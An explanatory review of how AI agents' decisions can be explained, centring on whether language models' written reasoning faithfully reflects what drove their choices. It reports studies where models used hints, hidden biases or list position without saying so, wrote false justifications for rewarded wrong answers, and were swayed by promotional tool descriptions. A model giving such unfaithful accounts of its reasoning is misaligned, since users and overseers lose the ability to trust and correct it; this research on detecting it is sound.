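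Results were weaker on a harder question. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to work out which of four goals a Pac-Man agent was pursuing. A description of the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps led to 34.9% correct answers, compared with 25% for guessing. About two thirds of that gain came from an agent that was trying to lose a life, which people could spot because its expected rewards were negative. Accuracy averaged about 30% across the other three goals. A video of the agent in a similar situation during training led to 53.0% correct answers. The reward explanation gave amounts and timing but didn't split the rewards by type, so the result isn't direct evidence against the bars. It does suggest that people struggle to infer a purpose from unlabelled numbers.

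*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) found user studies in only 55 of 238 papers, which is little evidence for a field of this size. Eight of the ten works that explain an action by its expected reward use reward decomposition.

### What a score leaves out

Splitting the value shows what the agent preferred, and in which respects, but not which features of the situation produced each part's value. If the ticket agent gives the reseller 7 for price, it may have read the price correctly or missed a booking fee. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The saliency maps in Anderson and colleagues' experiment were an attempt to show which features mattered.

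Reward decomposition also has to be built in from the start. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) notes that developers must design both the agent and its rewards to support it. This isn't always possible, because some tasks have no natural set of reward types.

Another limit is that nobody can in general recover an agent's intended outcome from an ordinary Q-function after training, as Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*. In their counterexample, an agent first goes up or down. Either way it then has one more move, which earns 2 points if it chooses well and 1 if it doesn't. Going up and going down are both worth 2, so the agent's value for the starting point is also 2, and no one can tell from that number whether the agent expects to go up or down.

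The proof covers cases with more than one best course of action, but the problem is broader because a value is an average over possible futures. A refund score of 4 might reflect a small refund that the user will probably claim, or a large one that they probably won't. Reward decomposition doesn't remove this ambiguity, since each part is also an average.

Running the agent forward in a simulator shows what would happen, which may differ from what it learned to expect. Yau and colleagues instead keep a second record during training, called a belief map. Whenever the agent updates an action's value, it uses the same rule to update a count of the situations it expects to reach after that action. Multiplying those counts by the rewards gives the action's value exactly if the program stores the counts and values in tables that start at zero. With neural networks, the match is only approximate.

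The map of a blackjack player that had learned from too few games and stopped drawing cards too early showed that it expected to go over 21 more often than a well-trained player did. That would be a satisfying answer to "why didn't you take another card?", and the action values alone couldn't supply it.

### Language-model agents that score their options

A language model doesn't normally produce action values, but developers can add a component that does. In *Best-of-Q* (2026), the model proposes three actions at each step, a separate small network estimates the future reward of each, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025), language models propose the actions, predict the outcome of each and estimate its value, and the agent again takes the action with the highest value. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a web agent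 that turns the user's request into a checklist of sub-goals. Before carrying out any proposed action, it scores each one from 0 to 1 by how well it advances those sub-goals.

When the agent takes the proposal with the highest score, the scores explain why it chose that proposal over another, even if they are wrong. *PRO-CUA* (2026) notes that a single mistaken preference by the scorer can directly decide what the agent does.

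These scores explain less than the reward bars. *AgentPRM* (2025) defines an action's value only as the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task. Buying from either seller gets the user a ticket. If the scorer learned from examples in which any valid ticket counted as success, its training would not have taught it to prefer one seller, and a tiny difference between its estimates would decide which seller the agent chose. A checklist comes closer to giving reasons, but the refund would count only if it was on the list.

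The scores also cover only the options that the language model proposed. If it proposed only three sellers, the option of asking the user has no score, and the explanation for not asking lies in how the model generated its proposals.

An agent's scores may not be reliable judgements of its options. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes overconfidence as a well-documented problem when language models rate their own steps, with mediocre work getting high marks. Its method therefore scores how much progress a step makes instead of how good the position is. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tested whether scorers do better when given a prediction of what each action will lead to. Adding the predictions improved the rankings, even though the scoring model and its training data stayed the same. A scorer that sees only the proposed click apparently lacks some information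 about its consequences.

Some developers use a scorer only during training. PRO-CUA, for example, rewards the model for proposals that the scorer accepts. The scores help shape the agent's behavior, but the trained model can act without scoring anything, leaving its user no ranking to inspect.

### Options compared in text

An agent may instead write, before it acts, that the reseller charges $44, that the museum charges $48 and allows refunds, and that the cheaper ticket seems best. This text ranks the options and may also give reasons for the ranking. But the model generates the tool call afterward as more text, and the software doesn't force the call to match the ranking.

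*LLM-First Search* (2025) describes a system in which the model's ranking determines the action. The system asks the model to estimate a value for each available action, carries out the one with the highest value and queues the others in order of value in case it needs them later. If the model gives the reseller 0.8 and the museum 0.7, those numbers determine the purchase. If the same numbers appeared in ordinary written reasoning, they might have determined the purchase, or the model might have already settled on the reseller and written numbers to fit. The text would look the same in both cases, so it takes an experiment to find out which happened.

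The queue is also useful for explanation because it preserves the rejected options and their order at the time of the choice, which most traces don't.

### When the agent writes down only one action

If the agent goes straight from the search results to the tool call, the only ranking left is in the model's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole tool call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input x and the tokens before it:

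P(a | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × P(w₃ | x, w₁, w₂) × …

Comparing the probabilities of buying from each seller is possible in principle but difficult in practice, because the same option can take many forms. The agent could ask the user about the ticket in thousands of different wordings, and the probability of asking is the sum over all those wordings. Written reasoning also complicates the comparison, because once the model has written "I'll buy from the reseller", the matching tool call is close to certain, and its probability no longer indicates how likely the agent was to choose differently.

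Repeating the step is easier. An investigator gives the model the same input many times, lets it write any reasoning afresh each time, and counts how often it requests each action. The surrounding application can discard the requests instead of carrying them out.

*Represented but Not Used* (2026) studies agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers stopped at pages that offered at least two products and drew 48 actions from the model. They then estimated each product's value to the agent by selecting it, letting the model continue several times and averaging the final reward. This gives two rankings of the same products, one by how often the model picks them and one by the average reward that follows, and the two can differ.

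Suppose that in 48 runs of the ticket decision, the agent bought from the reseller 36 times, bought from the museum 9 times and asked the user a question 3 times. The estimated probabilities would be 75%, 19% and 6%. The standard error of an estimated probability p from n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for the reseller is about 6 percentage points. The reseller is therefore clearly first, but the order of the other two is less certain. An option the agent never chose in 48 runs could still have a true probability of up to about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

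The sampling settings also affect which options appear. Temperature controls how much the model favours its most likely tokens. At zero, the agent should take nearly the same action every time, which reveals only its top option. *Represented but Not Used* set the temperature to 0.7 and also cut off the least likely tokens, which can make rare options disappear. It kept only clicks on valid products, which suited its purpose, but in the ticket example the same filter would discard every run in which the agent asked the user.

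Frequencies can also show that there is little to explain. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025) points out that reinforcement-learning agents may give a rejected action only a slightly lower probability than the chosen one. If the ticket agent bought from the reseller in 25 runs and from the museum in 23, chance largely decided any single purchase, and it would be misleading to say confidently that the agent chose a seller "because it was cheaper".

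A lopsided count is harder to interpret because an agent that compares prices and an agent that always takes the first result would both choose the reseller 48 times out of 48.

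## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

A ticket agent that compares prices and one that takes the first result can both show the caption "cheapest option". The caption is equally convincing in both cases, but it gives the real reason only for the agent that compared prices.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either one without the other. For example, a second model trained on explanations that people wrote will produce convincing text about decisions it had no part in. "I took the first result" would be a faithful explanation from the second ticket agent, though most users would think it a poor reason.

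Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation beside it shows how the program made the prediction.

People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because the nicer-looking highlights appear with the right answers, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

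"The process" is harder to define. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, only assumptions behind the tests researchers used. One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two ticket agents violate it as long as the cheapest seller is listed first, because they make the same choice through different reasoning. Reordering the list would make them choose differently, but the assumption can fail even when two systems agree on every possible input. For example, two sorting programs can always return the same list by different steps.

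### Honesty, correctness and agreement

An unfaithful explanation is not enough to show deception, because honesty depends on whether speakers say what they believe. Someone who misremembers why they bought a car gives an honest but wrong account, and someone who means to lie about their motive can state the true one by accident. A model can likewise give a false account of its choice without concealing a true one.

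An explanation can also be faithful when the choice it explains is a bad one. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that explanations must cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes, so a test of faithfulness shouldn't judge explanations by the answers people consider correct. And a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning written beside it is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without comment. It gives the correct perimeter, 30, although the written value of 16 would have led to 33.

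Agreement between rationale and action proves little either, since "cheapest option" fits the purchase whatever process led to it.

### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can fail by including something false about the system or by leaving out part of the system. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) call the first a lack of soundness and the second a lack of completeness. They built a program that sorts messages into folders and shows the user which words influenced each decision.

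Simplifying an explanation reduces its soundness or its completeness. Describing a neural network as a short list of rules reduces soundness, because the rules describe a different model. Explaining a model with 10,000 features by its ten most important features reduces completeness. Nobody could read a fully complete account of a language model's choice, so a more practical standard for agents is that the explanation includes every decisive factor.

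In the reward-decomposition example, which used invented scores, the reseller scored 3 points higher on price, 2 higher on speed and 4 lower on the refund. The agent had no score for reviews.

| Rationale for the reseller over the museum | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheaper and faster, which outweighed the refund" | Yes | Yes |
| "Cheaper" | Yes | No, since price alone would have lost to the refund |
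| "Cheaper, faster and better reviewed, which outweighed the refund" | No, since reviews played no part | Yes |
| "Better reviewed" | No | No |

Barez and colleagues use "soundness" differently, to mean that the reasoning itself meets standards such as logical correctness. They write that this is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly, but then list it among four jointly necessary conditions. The first position is better, because if an agent misread a price, a faithful explanation has to include the misreading. Their other conditions are completeness, causal relevance (changing a stated step would change the conclusion) and causal dependence (the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning, not on a hidden factor).

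### What a comparison has to get right

When a user asks why an agent chose one option rather than another, a faithful answer has to name what separated the two, as Lipton's test requires. It must also be right about how the agent came to reject or overlook the other option. Suppose the agent bought a ticket from a reseller rather than from the museum. It may have compared the two tickets and preferred the reseller's, ruled the museum out because of some condition, or never considered the museum. If it stopped at the first result without reading the museum's price, "The museum charges $4 more" is true but unfaithful, because the museum's price played no part in the choice.

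*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes "why P rather than Q?" from "why P but Q?", which compares two events that both happened, in different situations. For example, a user might ask why the agent bought from the reseller today but from the museum last week. If the reseller was $4 cheaper both times, price can't explain the change, even if the caption gives it as the reason. The explanation must be either chance or something that differed between the two weeks, such as the order of the list.

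### From "the model read it" to "that is why"

Many people take written reasoning to be faithful without further checks. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and by its count 21.7% rested a method or a safety claim on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The argument for trusting it goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes its reasoning before it makes the tool call.
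2. It generates the tool call from an input that includes this reasoning.
3. The reasoning therefore helps to cause the tool call.
4. Read as English, the reasoning gives grounds for the choice, such as a lower price.
5. Those grounds are therefore why the agent made the choice.

The first two premises describe how these models work, and anyone can check the fourth by reading. The trouble lies in the two inferences.

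Step 3 doesn't follow, because later computation may ignore the written reasoning, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the reasoning and one that bypasses it. The list of sellers is still in the input when the ticket agent generates its tool call, so the order of the list can affect the purchase directly, whatever the agent wrote about prices. (The agent may even have settled on a seller before it began to write, which researchers investigate with probes.)

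Step 5 can fail even when the reasoning does affect the action. Being first in the list might make the model more likely to write favourable things about the reseller, and those sentences might then lead to the purchase, but a reader would not learn that the list order had an influence. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that hints a model never mentions can still act through its reasoning in this way. It reasonably argues that written reasoning shouldn't be dismissed altogether, since it can still affect the action.

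### Text as a computer's working memory

A deeper objection to step 5 is that the words may not mean to the model what they mean to a reader. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write whatever helps them carry on, which might leave out most of the working and include private abbreviations that an outsider would misread.

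A language model is in a similar position, since it produces one token at a time and each step starts from the text so far:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here Sₖ is the text after k steps, M(Sₖ) is the next token the model generates from it, and ⊕ means adding that token to the end. Levy and colleagues call the tokens "state", the computing term for information a program keeps so that it can continue. State has to support the next step but doesn't have to record how the program got there.

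Their example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all the earlier ones. It needs the first five to get 42, but the list shows none of the multiplication and addition involved. Another program could add 10 to every number before writing it down and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and work just as well, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would get every one wrong. In the same way, "the reseller is cheaper" could in principle work inside a model as a signal to take the first result.

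These examples show that text can be useful to a model and misleading to a reader. Levy and colleagues go further and say without qualification that the reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. They cite experiments in which models left out factors that had influenced them, or answered well after writing irrelevant text. These experiments show only that reasoning is sometimes unfaithful. Levy and colleagues also concede that training on so much human language may make models more likely to use words in their ordinary sense.

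*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives that possibility some support. Models trained on correct worked solutions to maths problems did far better on longer problems than models trained on swapped or heavily shuffled ones. The meaning of the text evidently mattered, although the reasoning that helped a model reach an answer wasn't always a correct derivation of it.

Levy and colleagues raise another difficulty, which better training may not remove. The same tokens would have to both advance the computation and describe it to a reader, and the best text for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

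### When the model can't do without the text

The best reply to the objection comes from Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that if a task is too hard for a model to answer without writing, the model can't have had the answer beforehand, so the writing isn't a rationalisation of it. Information that the model needs must pass through the text, where a reader has a chance of finding it. On this view, the known cases of unfaithful reasoning came from tasks that the models could do without writing anything.

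The argument alone shows that the text carries information, but not that the information is in plain English. The program that adds 10 to each Catalan number also needs its list, even though the list is in code. The reply therefore also needs experiments showing that models seldom use such codes. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, report that the two earlier studies that clearly tested necessary reasoning found it perfectly or almost perfectly informative about what the researchers were looking for.

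Their own results are less reassuring. They argue that a model may need to write in order to reach an answer without needing to write about every factor that influences it. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, up to 22 facts about a patient and asked it to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses. For their strictest test they kept only cases where the model, made to answer without reasoning, gave the correct diagnosis with a probability below 1%. They then removed one fact at a time, sampled at least a thousand answers with and without it, and calculated

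R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. R is the smallest share of the correct answers that the fact must have influenced, on the assumption that removing it doesn't make other routes to the answer less likely.

Where a fact had a clear effect, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never gave either one as a reason. To test whether the facts affected the answers without going through that reasoning, Bürger and colleagues inserted each fact only after the model had written enough to settle on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore went through the written reasoning without being disclosed there.

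Bürger and colleagues studied only models of up to 31 billion parameters, and they relied on another model to judge what the reasoning had used. Even so, their result shows that reasoning can be necessary without being faithful. They expect reasoning to reveal a factor when the task forces the model to spend many consecutive steps on it. This may apply to an agent working out whether six train connections fit together. But an agent can compare $44 with $48 without writing anything, so the necessity argument gives little reason to trust its explanation in the museum ticket case.

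### Four hard cases

Suppose the reseller also had better reviews, and the agent considered them but would have bought from it on price anyway. If the agent explained choosing the reseller over the museum by saying "It had better reviews", the statement would be true but the explanation would be unfaithful, because it implies that the reviews decided the choice. "It also had better reviews" would be sound. Whether a rationale is faithful depends on whether its reasons are real and on how much influence it claims for them. Bürger and colleagues also warn that a factor that raises the chance of a choice by one percentage point may matter only when the options are nearly tied, and that it would be odd to fault a rationale for omitting it.

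Suppose the lower price and a line in the agent's instructions favouring the reseller would each have been enough to make the agent choose that seller. If an investigator makes the prices equal but keeps the line, or deletes the line but keeps the original prices, the agent still buys from the reseller. Neither reason seems to matter when tested alone, because only removing both changes the purchase. Barez and colleagues' condition of causal relevance would wrongly rule out both reasons, although they describe such redundant routes as common in language models. A faithful rationale names both. One that mentions only price is sound but incomplete, and it would mislead a user who tried to correct the agent by saying that a refund is worth more than $4.

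The formula for R has the same limitation. Bürger and colleagues imagine a model that relies on a certain laboratory value whenever it is available, but can reach the right diagnosis from other evidence half the time. R would be 50% even though the value influenced every answer, so they treat R as a minimum.

Even when an agent's reasoning is faithful, a summary of it can mislead. Suppose the agent writes that the reseller charges $44, that the museum charges $48, and that it will follow the instruction favouring the reseller. A second model condenses this to "Compared the two prices and bought from the reseller". The summary is accurate but omits the instruction, so the reader will conclude that price decided the purchase. The user needs the raw reasoning to match the choice and the summary to keep what decided it, and these have to be checked separately.

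The fourth case occurred in a real experiment. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) simulated groups of language-model agents that had to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Each agent generated an answer followed by a one-sentence reason. The software then estimated the model's probability of each action, adjusted the probabilities for temperature, and drew an action at random according to them, so the action taken could differ from the agent's answer. When the drawn action contradicted the reason, the software discarded the reason. If other agents were going to see the reason, the software also asked the model for a new one that fit the action.

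In the runs with visible reasons, the draw contradicted the original reason in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. The agents supplied a new reason in 11.0% of decisions and none in the other 16.2%. Magistrali and Shani describe the new reasons as post hoc justifications, which is accurate because the software had already fixed the action. An observer who compared reasons with actions would have found them in agreement because the procedure removed the conflicts.

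A new reason might still cite evidence that had made dismissal more likely, such as matching backup records. But it couldn't explain why the agent dismissed the alert rather than escalating it on that occasion. A faithful explanation would give the evidence, the probability and the random draw. The reasons that stayed the same also deserve caution, because the model wrote them after its answer and they did not influence the draw.

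### How faithful, and at what level

An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can always find an input on which an explanation method fails, and they call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. For example, an agent's written reasoning might accurately describe how it plans a route but not how it picks a seller.

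*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. Reasoning scores high when what the model relies on matches what the text presents as its support. However, faithfulness is difficult to express as a single number. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data.

Degrees also matter because models choose partly at random. If an investigator removes a fact and the agent then chooses differently, the change may be due to chance. Bürger and colleagues explain that fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because a small change in the input can change the generated text even if the removed fact was irrelevant. They conclude that such experiments can show how often a fact influences a kind of answer, but not whether it influenced one particular answer. For example, the experiments can tell a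 user what usually influences the agent's ticket purchases, but not why it bought a particular ticket.

Faithfulness also depends on the level of description. Barez and colleagues require written reasoning to be a correct causal abstraction, which is a simpler model whose causes and effects correspond to those of the real system. It doesn't have to report every internal computation. For example, the explanation "It buys from the cheaper seller" predicts that swapping the prices will change the purchase and that reordering the list won't. If both predictions hold, the explanation can be faithful without describing the network's internals.

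Researchers who look inside the network may get different results depending on which layer, or stage of computation, they examine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the concepts active during a model's reasoning also drive the answer it gives directly (*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*). The result varied substantially between layers and was strongest in the middle to late ones.

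More detail gives an explanation more chances to be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used. A less detailed explanation, such as "I added the two numbers", would have been faithful.

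## Testing stated reasons by changing what the agent sees

The caption "cheapest option" implies that swapping the two prices would change the purchase and that reordering the sellers would not. An intervention test checks such implications by changing one thing in the agent's input and letting it choose again. (Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal activations, which requires access to the model itself.)

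### Swapping the order of the sellers

For the museum ticket, the test could run as follows:

1. Save the input from which the agent chose, including the search results, and block any real purchase.
2. Run the step many times from that input, and count how often the agent picks each seller.
3. Change one feature. Here, the museum moves to the top of the list, while the prices, refund terms and wording stay the same.
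4. Run the step the same number of times again and compare the counts.
5. If the choice shifted, read the rationales from both sets of runs and see whether they account for the shift.

Suppose the agent buys from the reseller in 36 of 48 runs when the reseller is at the top, and in 14 of 48 when the museum is at the top. The reseller's share falls from 75% to 29%, a difference of 46 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, so the order clearly matters. A fall from 36 runs to 32 would be weak evidence that the order matters, because two batches of 48 runs from the same input often differ by that much.

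Suppose the agent's rationale is "cheapest option" whenever it buys from the reseller and "refundable for only $4 more" whenever it buys from the museum. Both statements are true, and neither mentions the order of the sellers. But they are inconsistent, since whether the agent considers a refund worth $4 seems to depend on which seller comes first. A user who sees only one run can't notice this.

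If the order made no difference, the stated reason, "cheapest option", would have passed one test. The investigator would still have to swap the prices, because the agent might be following an instruction that favours the reseller.

### One debt ratio, two descriptions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on seven language models that screened job, loan and university applications. Another language model proposed features that might sway the decisions and wrote paired versions of each application that differed in one feature. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other, without citing religion in either case. It called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but said in the approval that creditworthiness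 outweighed the same ratio.

A single pair like this could be due to chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore counted how often the decision flipped in each direction, since chance flips should be about equally common both ways. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, with about 90 more flips in their favor than against them. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large (p < 0.000001). The model cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases, which includes cases where it dismissed religion as irrelevant but not those where it only repeated the applicant's religion from the application.

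Each of the seven models mostly left at least one influence out of its reasoning. These influences usually had an effect of between 2 and 6 points. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a model's instructions. The method found 85% of the biases the model was supposed to hide and correctly excluded all of those it was supposed to state openly. The results describe tendencies across many applications, so the flip in the pair above may still have been due to chance.

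### The hint experiments

Most tests of written reasoning have used quiz questions instead of decisions like these. Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me*, they took a set of hard reasoning tasks and added features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

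In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried this on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). The researchers also rewarded models for wrong answers that matched the hints. The models then often wrote false justifications for those answers. *Lie to Me* reports that they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time in this setting.

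*Lie to Me* itself extends the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, DeepSeek R1 among them. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model's answer changed and the new answer was the hinted one. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size said little about where it would fall. The kind of hint made a large difference:

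| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, so it is the closest to the ticket example. It changed just 186 answers, too few for the comparison.

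These percentages depend heavily on the method of measurement. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's test, perhaps partly because the newer hints were more explicit. A second way of judging the same texts raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Each condition also ran only once, so some answers may have changed to the hinted one by chance. Such cases still counted against the model, even though the hint had no influence to acknowledge.

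Users who see only the final answer are also much less likely to learn about the hint than those who see the reasoning. In a rough keyword search, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of influenced cases and the final answer in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Lie to Me* interprets this gap as suppression, though a short answer may just leave out most of the reasoning.

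### Whether an unmentioned hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A few sentences can't report everything in a model's computation, and leaving out one influence doesn't make the rest false. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the texts did not mention a hint that had changed the answer, and then examined those texts in other ways.

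They first replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in up to 60% for one model. They also trained models to unlearn individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the texts they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. Both results show that the reasoning affected the model's answers, but not that a reader would learn from it why the model chose them.

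Next, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k responses from n. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. The paper interprets the rise as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete and that more attempts produce a mention of the hint.

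This is the weakest part of their case. The probability of at least one mention can never fall as k grows, whatever the reason for the omissions. If each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the probability of a mention in at least one of 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but a user normally sees only one response. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the rates for two other hints stayed nearly flat as k grew, which they think random mentions wouldn't explain. But the rate would also stay nearly flat for a hint that models almost never mention.

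Their causal mediation analysis is stronger. It separates the influence that a hint has directly from the influence that passes through the written reasoning:

Direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

In these formulas, p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question and x_h is the question with the hint. The reasoning is c if the model wrote it without the hint and c_h if it wrote it with the hint. To measure the indirect effect in the ticket example, we would show the agent the original list with reasoning from a run in which the museum came first. If the agent then bought from the museum more often, the list order would have affected its choice through the reasoning. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

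So a text that omits a hint can still help produce the answer, but that doesn't make it a good explanation. A contrastive explanation has to name the hint, because the hint is what changed the answer. A text that passes on the hint's influence without mentioning it leaves the reader as badly informed as a text that plays no part in the answer, much like the diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the hint experiments don't prove the stated reasons false, but the experiments do show that a decisive reason is missing.

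(The model that judged whether texts mentioned a hint was also poor at it. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on texts with none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.)

### What moves an agent's choice of tool

Agents often pick tools from registries, directories where each provider describes its own tool. *Advertising to Agents* (Haochuan Wang, 2026) varied these descriptions for two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. In each trial, the model read a request and two listings and had to call one tool. Every trial ran with the listings in both orders. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often the model picked the tool whose description was altered.

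| Change to one listing | nano | mini |
|---|---|---|
| Add one superlative, such as "world-class" | +31 | +39 |
| Add a specification that someone could check | +28 | +40 |
| Add four kinds of praise together | +44 | +43 |
| Place it first instead of second, with identical listings | +72 | +72 |

The praise contained no information about what the tool could do, but it influenced the models at least as much as a checkable fact. On three kinds of task that Wang had held back until the analysis was settled, the four kinds of praise together still added 35 and 31 points. The order effect doesn't always favor the same position. In an earlier exploratory study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time.

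Praise could also lead a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language, but when the problem was a numerical limit, such as 3 recipients for an email to 120 people, praise raised nano's wrong picks from 16% to 51%. Presenting the limits as structured fields, with no sales text, raised its correct picks from 49% to 88%. Most of that gain came from removing the sales text, since nano already chose correctly 84% of the time when the limits were in ordinary prose without praise.

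These results don't show whether the models would have given honest reasons. Wang planned to study reasoning traces but didn't, and the models had to call a tool within 64 tokens. An agent that explained its choice by writing "the listing calls it world-class" would have been easily swayed, but its explanation would have been faithful.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools, with 100 requests per group. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. If nothing but the task mattered, each tool should receive a fifth of the calls, and so should each place in the list. They measured the departure from equal shares as

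δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

where K is the number of tools and Pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i, or to place i. An agent that always called the first tool in the list would score 0.8 for place and 0 for tool, because the rotation brings every tool to the top equally often. An agent loyal to one provider would score the reverse. All seven models showed both kinds of bias. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.50 for place and 0.25 for tool, while the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.17 and 0.33.

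The best predictor of which tool the models chose was how closely its description matched the request, and small changes to descriptions could shift the choice. The models wrote brief reasoning before each call, but these bias scores count only the calls. The scores therefore show some causes of the choices but don't test the reasoning the models wrote.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, came closer to testing both. Their shopping agents looked at a page of eight products in two rows and had to explain their criteria before buying one. Over about 500 arrangements for each of eight product types, the researchers randomly varied each product's place, labels, price and ratings. They then fitted a model in which the probability of choosing product j is

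P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σₖ exp(U_k)

and U_j adds up the effects of everything the page shows about that product. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to U, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by about 3.4. If the same estimates applied to the museum ticket, costing $44 instead of $48 would multiply the odds by only 1.15. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove the effect.

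Allouah and colleagues examined the written explanations in a separate experiment where the listings were identical except that one had a better price or rating. Agents that failed to choose the better listing explained their choice in one of three ways. Some described all the products as identical. Others acknowledged the best product but gave no reason for passing it over, and the rest gave a reason, such as a preference for the "standard" price. Since the listings otherwise differed only in their place on the page, the stated preference may have rationalised a choice based on position. Moving the chosen listing and repeating the choice would help to show whether it did.

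### Where reasoning and action part ways

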